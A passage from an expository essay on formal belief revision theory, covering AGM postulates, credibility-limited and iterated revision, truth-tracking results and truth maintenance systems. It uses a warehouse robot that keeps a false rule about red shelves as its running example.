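| Not red, package stayed | 3 |

The belief that the shelf is red has entrenchment 1, because the most plausible world where it is false has rank 1. The claim "if the shelf is red, its package fell" has entrenchment 2. When this robot learns that the package stayed up, it rules out the rank-1 world, where the package fell, and selects the world "red, package stayed". It therefore keeps the less entrenched belief and gives up the more entrenched one. A high rank makes a false rule harder to remove in some cases, but it does not always protect the rule.

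Defenders can reply that the agent does make a minimal change, because it moves to the closest worlds in which the input is true. Rott answers that "closest" is an interpretation of the ordering, and that the mathematics would work equally well if one read the same ranking in reverse. He finds that only two postulates, inclusion and vacuity, suit a minimal-change reading. Both take effect when the input is compatible with the agent's existing beliefs, as it is when one of the agent's predictions succeeds.

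### Why successful predictions change nothing

Suppose an agent with consistent beliefs already expects p, and p then happens.

1. Since the agent believes p and its beliefs are consistent, ¬p is not in K.
2. By inclusion and vacuity, it follows that K ∗ p = K + p.
3. Since p is already in K, adding it makes no difference: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}) = Cn(K) = K.

Therefore K ∗ p = K. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, call this property *confirmation*. Any false belief in K before the revision is still there afterwards.

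In the warehouse, the robot loads a red shelf beside the dock, expects to lose the package and loses it. It then uses grey shelves for a year, expects them to hold their packages and is right every day. Its belief set stays the same throughout. So many inputs may shift the ordering behind those beliefs, which theories of repeated revision address, but no such shift can make an expected outcome remove a belief.

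The problem extends to inputs that the robot had no view about.

| Input | Relation to the robot's beliefs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The package on red shelf 12 fell. | Already believed | Nothing changes. |
| A lorry was unloading when it fell. | Neither believed nor contradicted | The robot adds the report and keeps its rule. |
| Red shelf 40 kept its package. | Contradicts the rule | The robot gives up the rule. |

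The robot could record a lorry at the dock every time a package fell, and each record would be compatible with "every red shelf drops its packages". It could accept the correct explanation, that traffic at the dock shakes packages loose, and still keep the rule, since a shelf can be red and stand beside the dock. The robot would give up the rule only if someone told it that some red shelf holds its packages, or something else that contradicts its beliefs.

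This argument shows that a false belief can persist, but not that success strengthens it, since a belief is either in the belief set or not. An AGM agent learns nothing from an outcome it expected, but neither does a Bayesian agent that gave the outcome probability 1. The two theories differ in the lorry case. A Bayesian agent that gave some probability to both explanations would shift towards the dock explanation as the records accumulated, because that explanation makes the records more probable. The AGM robot already has its belief about colour, and the records never give it a reason to doubt that belief.

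### Evidence that should end a belief without contradicting it

Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, argue that vacuity fails in cases like this. They describe a bag that holds either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. An agent repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. If the bag holds six red balls, the agent will normally reach a draw after which the evidence is just strong enough to believe that it does. That draw must be red, since a black ball would have been evidence against this.

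Suppose the next ball is black. The agent should now suspend judgement about whether the bag is biased. A red ball is 1.2 times as likely from the biased bag as from the fair one, and a black ball 0.8 times as likely, so together the two draws multiply the odds of bias by 0.96. The evidence for bias is therefore slightly weaker than it was before the red ball, when it was not yet strong enough to justify belief. But four balls in ten are black even in the biased bag, so the black ball does not contradict the agent's belief, and Vacuity requires the agent to keep it.

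The same thing can happen with a fair coin that someone will toss until it lands heads. Suppose an agent believes an outcome only if it is at least 95 per cent probable. It starts by believing that the coin will need at most five tosses, which has a probability of 31/32. The first toss lands tails, which is consistent with that belief. The probability that four more tosses will be enough is only 15/16, so the agent should give up its original belief. It should now believe only that the coin will need at most six tosses in total, which has a probability of 31/32.

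In Goodman and Salow's last case of this kind, Bjorn weighs himself on two cheap scales. The first reads 180 pounds, and he believes that his weight is within four pounds of that, between 176 and 184. The second reads 184, which is within that range. He should now rely on the average, 182, with a narrower margin of about 2.8 pounds, which allows for weights up to 184.8. He therefore no longer believes that he weighs at most 184. If the scales' errors follow a normal distribution and his margins give 95 per cent confidence, more than a third of second readings would make him give up a belief even though they contradicted none of his beliefs.

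In all three cases, the agent's beliefs go beyond its evidence, and new evidence can weaken the support for a belief without contradicting it. Vacuity cannot account for this weakening, because it applies to a belief set that does not record how well the evidence supports each belief. On Goodman and Salow's approach, a robot that had counted the dock as a possible cause could lose its belief about colour as the records of lorries accumulated.

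They also reject AGM's Confirmation principle, under which an agent gains no new beliefs from hearing what it already believes. Suppose that, instead of watching the coin, the agent asks someone whether it landed heads within five tosses, and the answer is yes. The agent already believed this, but now it has the fact as evidence. The probability that four tosses were enough, given that fact, is 30/31, so the agent can now believe that too, which Confirmation would forbid.

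This criticism only partly helps with false beliefs that predict correctly. In the probabilistic models that Goodman and Salow use for the coin, learning something one already believes can add beliefs but never removes any. They also describe cases in which it does seem to remove some, and extend their models to allow for them. But a theory that gives up vacuity may still leave the robot's false rule unchanged each time the rule correctly predicts a fall.

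Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, drop vacuity in a different way. They give each possible world a range of plausibility instead of a single rank, and treat one world as more plausible than another only if their ranges do not overlap. In a warehouse version of one of their examples, the robot doesn't know the colour of shelf 12 and believes only that if the shelf is red, its package falls. It then hears that the package stayed up. Vacuity requires it to keep the rule and conclude that the shelf is not red. If the ranges for "red, package stayed" and "not red, package stayed" overlap, the robot instead gives up the rule and remains undecided about the colour. Booth and Varzinczak note that ranking every world that fits the agent's beliefs strictly above every world that does not restores vacuity.

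### Replies on behalf of vacuity

A defender of AGM might say that the agent should never have believed that the bag was biased, since it could have given the bias a high probability and left the matter open. Goodman and Salow reply that if a long run of draws cannot justify a belief about a bag, it is hard to see how evidence could justify beliefs in science. The defender's answer would also exclude much of what AGM is meant to cover, since most general beliefs, like the robot's rule about red shelves, go beyond the evidence for them.

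Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, follow Stalnaker in arguing that many alleged counterexamples to AGM's postulates leave out what the agent believes about its sources. In their illustration, Ann reports that a coin in one box shows tails, and Bob reports the same of a coin in another. Charles, who is more reliable than either, then says that Ann's coin shows heads. Whether one should still trust Bob depends on whether one thought that the coins, or the reports about them, were connected. A description that leaves this open cannot show that a postulate gives the wrong answer. Pacuit and colleagues still fault AGM for offering no clear way to tell a counterexample from a misapplication.

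This reply works better for informants than for the bag, where the agent knows both possible contents and exactly how the draws work. The agent could also believe that its evidence for bias is only just sufficient and that a black ball would make it insufficient. After drawing a black ball, it would have to believe that its evidence is insufficient and, by vacuity, still believe that the bag is biased.

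An input can also be described in so much detail that the agent could not have expected it. A robot may expect a package to fall without expecting it to land on its left corner. Goodman and Salow acknowledge that such descriptions can save principles about learning what one already believes, because those principles then never apply. But the robot still keeps its rule, because vacuity also covers unexpected details that are compatible with its beliefs.

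Lin models the case of the three composers with an incomplete ordering, on which the agent would give up its belief that Satie is French if it learned that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. Goodman and Salow, who credit the point to Ginger Schultheis, observe that the agent would also give up the belief if it learned that Verdi and Satie are *not* compatriots. If either answer would make the agent drop the belief, it is hard to see why it should hold the belief now. This objection to incomplete orderings does not apply to the bag case, because the agent there would keep its belief after another red ball.

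Even someone who accepts vacuity as an ideal may doubt that it is good advice for an agent that has already made a mistake. Lin imagines an agent that believed A, learned B and, for no good reason, switched from A to ¬A. It then learns C, which is compatible with everything it believes. *Preservation* is the half of vacuity that requires an agent to keep all its old beliefs in such a case, so the agent must keep ¬A. But anyone who thinks preservation is a good standard should want the agent to return to A, as if it had never violated preservation. Lin concludes that preservation cannot bind every agent at every moment. It might still describe a perfectly rational agent that has never violated it, or a good long-term strategy, but its defenders would then have to explain what it implies for imperfect agents. The robot is such an agent if it adopted its rule too hastily after a few falls.

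### When the input is false

The success postulate guarantees correction, but it can also introduce errors because it applies to false inputs as well as true ones. If the robot correctly believes that a package stayed up and a faulty sensor reports that it fell, success requires the robot to accept the report, and consistency then requires it to give up its true belief.

One way to avoid this problem is to restrict what counts as an input. Goodman and Salow treat learning as gaining knowledge, and since only truths can be known, an agent never learns anything false. The robot would learn that the sensor *signalled* a fall, and would then have to decide whether a fall had occurred.

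This protects true beliefs but weakens the argument from success. "The worker said that red shelf 40 kept its package" may be certainly true, but it does not contradict the robot's rule, because workers can be wrong. Unless the robot already believed that the worker would not say this, vacuity lets it add the sentence and keep the rule. If the input is instead "red shelf 40 kept its package", it contradicts the rule but may be false. AGM leaves the choice between these two inputs to whoever applies it.

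### Letting the agent refuse

Many researchers therefore give up the success postulate because, as Almeida and Casals report, not all new information deserves automatic acceptance. In *credibility-limited revision*, the agent has a set C of credible sentences. If an input is in C, the agent revises by it as in AGM; otherwise, its belief set doesn't change. In *screened revision*, an earlier proposal by Makinson, the agent has core beliefs that it will not give up, and it rejects any input that contradicts them. *Selective revision* lets the agent accept part of a message, so the robot might believe that a package stayed up without believing that the shelf was red.

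Garapa and colleagues study a version with two levels of credibility:

- If p is highly credible, the result is K ∗ p, as in AGM.
- If p is less credible, the result is K ∩ (K ∗ p). The agent stops believing ¬p but does not accept p.
- If p is not credible at all, the result is K.

The middle level suits a report from a sensor that is sometimes wrong. The robot that had expected the package to fall would become undecided about it and could send someone to look. This doubt would be enough to make the camera-first robot drop the rule as well, while the rule-first robot would keep the rule and become undecided about the shelf's colour.

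An outright refusal can protect a false belief completely. The account that Garapa and colleagues adopt requires that if p is not credible and q is, then K ∗ q must contain ¬p. The rationale is that an agent that finds p too incredible to accept should not lose its belief in ¬p through some other report. Suppose the robot finds it incredible that shelf 12 could be red and keep its package. It refuses any report that says so, and it must also keep the belief "if shelf 12 is red, its package fell" after every credible input. If it then accepts that the package stayed up, it has to conclude that the shelf is not red, even if its ordering once allowed it to blame its camera instead.

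AGM's maximality condition ruled out this kind of immunity for any belief about the world. In Grove's sphere model, some worlds now lie outside every sphere, so no revision can reach them. If the actual world is one of these, no number of reports will lead the robot to describe it correctly unless its standards of credibility change.

How much damage this does depends on where those standards come from. A set that excluded only reports from broken sensors would block many falsehoods and few truths. But C contains only sentences, not who asserted them, so "red shelf 40 kept its package" is treated the same whether it comes from a broken sensor or an experienced worker. Garapa and colleagues mention that an agent may also refuse an input because it contradicts highly entrenched beliefs. A robot that did this would use its false rule to reject the reports that could correct that rule. Being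 able to refuse inputs also doesn't help when predictions succeed, because Garapa and colleagues' operation still satisfies confirmation.

An agent that rejects a claim may still accept it later. Booth and Varzinczak give the example of someone who hears that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today. The listener rejects the claim at first, but is willing to accept it after learning that the king visited a local school. In Booth and Varzinczak's models, an agent can reject a sentence on its own and accept it together with an explanation. The usual accounts exclude this, because they require every consequence of a credible sentence to be credible too. In such a model, the robot could refuse to believe that a red shelf had kept its package, yet accept the same report from a worker who added that the shelf had been moved away from the dock. But the worker would have little reason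 to mention the move without already suspecting that the shelf's position mattered.

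## Repeated revision and whether it reaches the truth

The robot hears reports all day, so its chance of losing a false belief depends on how each revision affects the next. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson wrote their postulates for a single revision, although, as Almeida and Casals point out, Doyle had already treated changes of mind over time as a separate problem.

### What AGM leaves open after the first revision

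AGM constrains some sequences of revisions. Suppose the robot learns p and then q, and q is compatible with what it believes after learning p. Inclusion and vacuity give (K ∗ p) ∗ q = (K ∗ p) + q, and the two postulates about conjunctions make this equal to K ∗ (p ∧ q). The robot therefore has the same beliefs as if it had learned p and q together.

The constraint no longer applies when a report contradicts the robot's current beliefs. After the worker's report about shelf 12, the rule-first robot believes that the shelf is not red and that its package stayed up. To handle another surprise, it needs a ranking of the worlds it now considers false. But an AGM revision returns only a belief set, which is why Friedman and Halpern (2018) conclude in *Belief Revision* that AGM does not support repeated revision. Under the postulates, the robot's new belief ranks at the top, and the other three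 worlds can take any of their thirteen possible orders, regardless of their previous order.

Freund and Lehmann add a postulate under which an agent that learns something contradicting its beliefs then believes only what it would if it had learned nothing else. They admit that the rule is severe, but it violates none of the original eight postulates.

### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in the 1990s to limit how a revision may change the plausibility ordering. In the table, the agent learns p first and q second.

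| Postulate | Formula | In plain words | Effect on the ordering when the agent learns p |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | If the later report implies the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference. | Worlds where p is true keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | If the later report contradicts the earlier one, the earlier one makes no difference. | Worlds where p is false keep their order among themselves. |
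| C3 | If p ∈ K ∗ q, then p ∈ (K ∗ p) ∗ q | If the agent would believe p after learning q alone, it still does after learning p and then q. | A p-world that was ahead of a ¬p-world stays ahead. |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ K ∗ q, then ¬p ∉ (K ∗ p) ∗ q | If learning q alone would not make the agent reject p, learning p first does not change that. | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world remains so. |

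Freund and Lehmann noticed that C2 contradicts AGM if revision depends only on the belief set and the input. For example, one robot believes that the shelf is red but is undecided about whether the package fell. Another believes that either the shelf is red and the package fell, or the shelf is not red and the package stayed. Both learn that the package fell, so by vacuity and inclusion both now believe exactly that the shelf is red and the package fell. Then both learn that the package did not fall. C2 requires each robot to respond as if it had never heard the earlier report, so the first must conclude that the shelf is red and the second that it is not. But the robots had the same beliefs just before the correction, so if revision depends only on beliefs and input, they must also have the same beliefs after it.

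Darwiche and Pearl's final version avoids the contradiction by revising an *epistemic state*, which contains an ordering as well as a belief set. K in the table therefore stands for an epistemic state, and the formulas compare the resulting beliefs.

C2 remains the most disputed of the four. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) describes the others as fairly uncontroversial and discusses an objection to C2 about an electronic circuit. A technician with no view about the circuit hears that its adder and multiplier both work, and then that the multiplier is broken. The second report contradicts the first, so C2 requires the technician to respond as if the first had never arrived. The technician must therefore stop believing the adder works, although nobody has questioned it. A defender can answer that the first message was two reports, one about each component, and that C2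 cancels only the one about the multiplier. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how someone divides a message into inputs.

### Natural revision, lexicographic revision and ranking functions

Many rules satisfy all four postulates. Craig Boutilier's *natural revision*, also called minimal revision, changes the ordering as little as possible. It moves the most plausible worlds where the input is true to the front and leaves the rest in their old order. *Lexicographic revision* moves every world where the input is true ahead of every world where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) notes that these requirements determine the new ordering completely.

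The two rules give different results in an example from Darwiche and Pearl. Someone sees a strange animal that appears to be a bird, then sees that it is red, and then hears from an expert that it is a mammal, not a bird. If all four worlds start equally plausible, both rules give the same ranking after the first input, with 0 as the most plausible rank.

| World | Both rules, after "bird" | Natural, after "red" | Natural, after "not a bird" | Lexicographic, after "red" | Lexicographic, after "not a bird" |
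|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Bird, not red | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Red, not a bird | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Not red, not a bird | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Under natural revision, the observer no longer has a view about the animal's colour, because the second input, "red", moved only the red bird forward and left the two mammal worlds tied. Under lexicographic revision, "red" also put the red mammal ahead of the mammal of another colour, so the observer still believes that the animal is red.

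Boutilier proved that when an input contradicts the agent's beliefs, the result of natural revision depends on the latest earlier stage at which the agent could have accepted the input without contradiction. The agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had if it had received the new input at that stage, without any of the inputs in between. Here that stage comes before the agent observed that the animal looked like a bird, so the agent loses the observation of its colour too.

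In *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, Jin and Thielscher object that the AGM and Darwiche-Pearl postulates together still permit rules that make an agent discard everything it has newly learned once it learns something that contradicts its beliefs. They propose an additional postulate, *independence*: if learning q alone would not make the agent reject p, then the agent must believe p after learning p and then q. For example, learning that an animal is a mammal gives no reason to deny that it is red, so an agent that first learned it was red must still believe this after learning that it is a mammal. Lexicographic revision satisfies independence, but natural revision does not.

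But forgetting is sometimes right. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) describes a hunter who believes a bird is red because a postman reported a red bird in a thicket. When the hunter finds no bird there, the belief about its colour should go too. A zoologist who reads that red birds have begun to populate the area has a more general belief, which should survive an empty thicket. The paper also describes a compromise, *restrained revision*, which moves the best worlds forward as natural revision does and gives the input only weak influence over the others. Restrained revision keeps the animal red in Darwiche and Pearl's example.

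Wolfgang Spohn's *ranking functions* replace the bare ordering with numbers, so that distances between worlds matter as well. A ranking function κ gives each world a number that measures how surprising it would be, and at least one world has rank 0. A sentence has the rank of its least surprising world. An agent believes p with *firmness* α if p has rank 0 and ¬p has rank α. To revise so that it believes p with firmness α, the agent computes new ranks:

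- κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(p), if p is true in w
- κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬p) + α, if p is false in w

The camera-first robot can use its old ranks as a ranking function when it hears that the package stayed up.

| World | Before | After accepting the report with firmness 1 | After accepting it with firmness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, package fell | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Red, package stayed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not red, package stayed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
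| Not red, package fell | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The rule never changes the difference in rank between two worlds where the input has the same truth value, so it satisfies C1 and C2. The revision is also reversible. If the worker withdraws the report and the robot accepts with firmness 1 that the package fell, the original ranks return, whatever firmness the robot used before.

The formula does not determine α, which must be specified separately. In the version that Darwiche and Pearl used to illustrate their postulates, an agent that did not already believe the input accepts it with firmness 1, the lowest degree that counts as belief. Friedman and Halpern call such choices ad hoc.

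### What counts as an observation

Friedman and Halpern argue more generally that nobody can judge a postulate without first saying what an epistemic state contains and what it means to observe something. The notation K ∗ p suggests that the belief set alone determines the agent's response, but the two robots above are a counterexample. The notation also suggests that an agent could learn any sentence, including a contradiction.

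They work out the case in which observations count as knowledge. The agent then accepts each observation with infinite firmness and can never observe p and later ¬p. C2 no longer excludes anything, because the sequences it covers cannot occur. The sequence about the strange animal can't occur either, at least as told, because the observer knew at the start only that the animal *looked* like a bird.

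In this setting, an observation that the agent already expected adds nothing to its beliefs but can change how it responds to later information. Suppose a guard believes that the north and south doors are both locked, and is firmer in the belief about the south door. On hearing that at least one is unlocked, the guard gives up the belief about the north door. If the guard had first tried the north door and found it locked, they would instead have concluded from the same message that the south door was unlocked. Daniel Lehmann had proposed a postulate that rules out this effect, and Friedman and Halpern use a case with the same structure to reject the postulate for observations that count as knowledge.

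If observations are only evidence, the success postulate also fails. Friedman and Halpern imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. The scientist drops a heavy textbook and a very light novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One such trial will probably not change the scientist's mind, though repeated trials might. Boutilier et al. (1998), in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*, model this by treating observations as noisy, and recover AGM as a special case.

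This critique shows that the choice between natural and lexicographic revision depends on facts about the agent's inputs that the postulates leave out but learning theorists state explicitly. It does not show that any of the postulates is wrong.

### Judging a rule by whether it reaches the truth

Formal learning theory studies which methods eventually reach the truth, and in which circumstances. Lin describes learning-theoretic accounts of belief revision as departing from the spirit of AGM, because they ultimately aim to find the truth rather than to match intuitions about rationality. A revision rule is defective if it fails to reach the truth even when all its evidence is true and nothing stays hidden, and an AGM theorist can't explain that failure by replying that a rational agent can be unlucky.

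Kelly (1998) compared the methods of Spohn, Boutilier, Darwiche and Pearl, and others by this standard and found that their power to learn "depends sharply on details". The main failure, which Kelly called *inductive amnesia*, is that some rules that require minimal change can predict future observations only if they cannot retain past ones.

Suppose, for example, that a shelf stands near two loading doors, A and B, and lorries shake it from door A only, from door B only, or from both. The robot's sensor reports only shakes, so it can show that a door shakes the shelf but never that a door does not. The robot uses natural revision and ranks "only A" first, "only B" second and "both" last.

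If both doors shake the shelf, the robot believes "only A" after a report about door A. After a report about door B, it moves the most plausible world that fits the report, "only B", to the front of its ranking and forgets what it learned about door A. The next report about A returns it to "only A", and it can alternate forever without considering "both".

Ranking "both" first would stop the forgetting, because every report fits it. But for the same reason, the robot could never discover that only one door shakes the shelf. Ties do not help either. If "both" ties with "only A", for instance, the robot may never decide between them.

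Lexicographic revision solves the problem with the original ordering. The report about A puts "only A" and "both" ahead of "only B". The report about B then moves "both" and "only B" to the front, with "both" first because of the earlier report. If only one door shakes the shelf, the robot correctly keeps believing that door is the cause.

With ranking functions, success can depend on α, the firmness with which the robot accepts each report. Suppose the three possibilities start with ranks 0, 1 and 2, and the robot hears about door A, then once about door B, and then only about door A. With firmness 1, it ends up permanently undecided between "only A" and "both", even though it has heard that door B shakes the shelf. With firmness 3, it believes "both" as soon as it has heard about each door, and it keeps that belief.

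### Which rules can learn everything learnable

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2019), in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision*, use the same structure of three worlds to prove that natural revision cannot learn everything that other methods can. Their general theorems make these assumptions:

- The agent considers at most countably many worlds and can make at most countably many kinds of observation.
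- No two worlds make exactly the same observations true.
- Every input is true.
- Every true observation arrives sooner or later.

An agent succeeds if, after finitely many inputs, it believes that the actual world is the case and never changes its mind again. It need not know that it has reached this point. A problem is *learnable* if some method succeeds whichever world is actual. A revision rule is *universal* if, for every learnable problem, the rule succeeds with some starting ordering.

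Baltag and colleagues prove that lexicographic revision is universal. *Conditioning*, which deletes every world where the input is false, is also universal. The proof for conditioning has four steps.

1. Suppose some method learns the problem. Then for each world s, there is a finite run of observations, all true in s, after which the method stays with s whatever further true observations follow. Otherwise someone could keep choosing true observations that made the method change its mind, while also working through everything observable in s, and the method would never settle.
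2. Call the observations in that run the *tell-tale* of s. No other world t can make the whole tell-tale true unless something observable in t is false in s. If there were such a t, the method would settle on s even when t was actual.
3. Put s ahead of every other world in which its tell-tale is true. Baltag and colleagues show how to enlarge the tell-tales so that these demands never form a circle.
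4. Once the tell-tale of the actual world has arrived, every other surviving world also makes it true and therefore ranks lower. Since all inputs are true, none of them deletes the actual world.

In the example with two doors, the tell-tale of "only A" is a single report about door A. That report is also true if both doors shake the shelf, so "only A" must rank ahead of "both". Like conditioning, lexicographic revision works because, when all inputs are true, the worlds that fit every input so far stay ranked first, in their original order.

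The theorem shows only that a suitable starting ordering exists, and some suitable orderings are strange. Suppose the number of loose bolts on a rack could be any whole number, and the robot hears only true upper bounds, such as "at most eight". If the robot starts out believing there are three and there are really five, it will never correct itself, because every upper bound on five also holds for three. The robot can learn the number, whatever it is, only if it finds each number more plausible than the one before it. Before its first report, it would then believe, of every number, that the true count is higher.

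Orderings in AGM usually have a most plausible world. Baltag and colleagues prove that with such orderings, no rule is universal if it leaves beliefs unchanged when an expected input arrives. AGM revision has that property, as the derivation from vacuity and inclusion showed. A universal rule becomes possible if the agent can also observe the negation of anything it can observe, such as "more than four". Any ordering that lists the worlds one after another, from a first world onwards, then works for both conditioning and lexicographic revision, because only finitely many worlds precede the actual one, and for each of them a true observation that rules it out must eventually arrive.

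Natural revision does better on such problems than its reputation suggests. In *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025) prove that it succeeds whenever each world has a finite set of observations that are jointly true only in that world. The agent starts with all worlds equally plausible. The actual world always stays among the most plausible because every input is true there, and each other world becomes less plausible than the actual one once an input rules it out. Every problem with finitely many worlds meets the finite-set condition if the negation of each observation is also observable.

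This result conflicts with part of the 2019 paper. Baltag and colleagues offer a problem with four worlds as proof that natural revision is not universal even when negations are observable, but their list of possible observations omits the negations. Baccini and colleagues' theorem shows that no finite counterexample exists. Natural revision still fails on some problems with observable negations and infinitely many worlds.

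### When some inputs are false

Baltag and colleagues also relax the assumption that every input is true. They allow finitely many false inputs, provided that the negation of each arrives later and every true observation eventually arrives. They assume that negations are observable. Under these conditions, lexicographic revision remains universal and the other two rules do not.

Conditioning fails at the first error, which permanently deletes the actual world. Lexicographic revision recovers because a correction cancels the mistaken input. Suppose the robot accepts a false p, then some other inputs, and finally ¬p. The last input puts all the ¬p-worlds ahead of all the p-worlds. Worlds within each group agree about p, so the mistake did not change their order relative to each other. The robot therefore ends up with the same ordering it would have had without the mistake.

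Baccini and colleagues show that natural revision can fail with only four worlds. In a warehouse version of their example, a red shelf stands at the quiet end of the building, and the robot starts with no opinion about the shelf. It hears two false reports, first that the shelf is by the dock and then that it isn't red. Next it hears that the shelf is red, and from then on only that the shelf is at the quiet end. These true reports correct both errors, but the first report about the quiet end makes the robot lose its belief about the colour, which it never regains. Another report about the colour would be enough to settle the question, but lexicographic revision reaches the truth without one.

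These results favour lexicographic revision for an agent whose sources sometimes make mistakes and later correct them. They do not cover a sensor that repeats the same error forever, or an agent whose own choices prevent it from making some observations. The warehouse robot is such an agent, since no one ever tells it what happens to a package on a red shelf at the quiet end.

### Hypotheses that predict the same outcomes

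The missing observation matters under every rule that satisfies C1. Let h be the robot's theory that colour makes packages fall, and let d be the rival theory that the dock makes them fall and colour has no effect. As in the other AGM examples, neither theory allows exceptions. Suppose the robot sees only red shelves by the dock and grey shelves at the quiet end.

1. Both theories entail each outcome p that the robot observes, so p is true in every h-world and every d-world.
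2. By C1, revising by p does not change the order among the worlds where p is true. It therefore leaves the h-worlds and d-worlds in the same order relative to one another.
3. The same holds for each later outcome, so the most plausible h-world and the most plausible d-world never change places.

If h starts ahead, no number of these outcomes will lead the robot to believe d. The actual world is a d-world, so it never becomes one of the most plausible worlds, and the robot always believes something false. This holds for natural revision, lexicographic revision and ranking functions. With ranking functions, the gap between h and d also stays the same size.

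C1 also prevents successful predictions from strengthening the false theory against this rival. AGM allows a robot to start trusting its rule over its camera after enough days without losses, but C1 forbids this. In two possible worlds, the grey shelves have kept their packages every day and the package on shelf 12 has stayed up. The rule has failed in one, and the camera was wrong about the colour in the other. Each day's success occurs in both worlds, so it cannot change their order of plausibility. The false theory can still become more plausible relative to theories that predicted something else.

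Bayesian updating has the same limit. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the evidence:

P(h | e) / P(d | e) = [P(e | h) / P(e | d)] × [P(h) / P(d)]

If both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. A robot that starts with odds of four to one in favour of colour still has those odds after seeing a hundred falls that each had a probability of 0.7 under either hypothesis. The limit therefore comes from the evidence and is not specific to AGM.

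Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proved that no well-behaved rule for turning probabilities into beliefs makes AGM revision match Bayesian updating in every case, a theorem discussed in *Probabilistic Stability* (Mierzewski, 2018). A Bayesian robot can also respond to small differences in probability, as with the records of lorries at the dock. Even when the odds stay fixed, it still gives the dock theory a probability of 20 per cent, which might lead it to run an experiment. The AGM robot's belief set contains the false theory. Its ordering ranks the dock theory as less plausible, but AGM has no rule for using that ranking to decide what to investigate.

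Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction raises a related problem. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". A ranking function can favour the green hypothesis, but Freitag and Zinke argue in *Ranks for the Riddle?* that ranking theory doesn't explain the ranks needed to do so. *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry* offers a justification from learning theory by showing that efficient methods of reaching the truth generalise to "all emeralds are green".

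That justification helps less in the warehouse. Someone who expects all emeralds to be green can check this after the date by examining new emeralds. The robot could work for years without seeing an outcome that distinguishes the colour theory from the dock theory. To reverse their order, it needs an input that is true under one and false under the other, which repainting a shelf would provide.

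## The case for tracking reasons as well as beliefs

The robot's daily work will never expose its false rule about red shelves, but someone who could inspect its reasoning could still find the flaw. The robot inferred a rule about every red shelf from a few falls beside the dock, without ruling out the dock as the cause. That inference was poor, even though the rule has worked well since.

AGM cannot express this criticism. A belief set may contain both the rule and the reports of the falls, but not the fact that the robot inferred one from the other. Logical closure also hides the connection, because a robot that believes r ("shelf 12 is red") and f ("its package fell") must also believe r → f and f → r. It can therefore derive f from r, or r from f, and the belief set doesn't show which it started with. A robot that guessed the rule could have the same belief set as one that read it in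 a normally reliable manual.

### Coherence and foundations

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) contrasts two views of what entitles an agent to keep a belief. On a *foundations theory*, an agent should hold a derived belief if and only if it has a non-circular argument for it from basic beliefs, so it must drop the belief when the last such argument fails. On a *coherence theory*, the agent may keep a belief, whatever its origin, as long as it fits logically with the rest, and should change its beliefs as little as possible. AGM is the standard example of a coherence theory, and Doyle's own truth maintenance system is the standard example of a foundations theory.

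The two views disagree about beliefs that have lost their support but have not been contradicted. If the robot discovers that its record of falls came from a different warehouse, a foundations theory requires it to give up its rule about red shelves. A coherence theory allows it to keep the rule, because the discovery does not show that any red shelf holds its packages.

### How truth maintenance works

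A truth maintenance system is one component of a larger reasoning program. It stores *nodes*, which usually stand for beliefs, and *justifications*, which record the steps that led to them. A node is "in" if the program believes it and "out" if the program has no valid reason to believe it, though an out node is not necessarily false. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a basic justification as a conclusion and two lists of nodes, an "inlist" and an "outlist". The justification is valid when every node on the inlist is in and every node on the outlist is out.

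A justification with two empty lists makes its conclusion a *premise*, which the program believes unconditionally. One with an outlist makes its conclusion an *assumption*, which the program believes for lack of evidence to the contrary. The robot's reasoning might look like this:

| Node | Inlist | Outlist |
|---|---|---|
| Falls: packages fell from red shelves | Empty (premise) | Empty |
| Colour: shelf 12 is red | Empty (premise) | Empty |
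| Rule: red shelves make packages fall | Falls | Other cause |
| Prediction: shelf 12 will drop its package | Rule, Colour | Empty |
| Other cause: something other than colour explains the falls | Traffic | Empty |
| Traffic: lorries shake the shelves by the dock | No justification yet | No justification yet |

At first, Traffic and Other cause are out, so the robot believes the rule and the prediction. A worker then reports that lorries shake the dockside shelves, and the robot records this as a premise.

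1. Traffic now has a valid justification, so it comes in.
2. Traffic is the only node on the inlist for Other cause, so Other cause comes in too.
3. Other cause is on the outlist for Rule, so the only justification for Rule is no longer valid and Rule goes out.
4. Prediction depended on Rule, so it also goes out.

An AGM agent would have kept the rule, because the report contradicts none of its beliefs.

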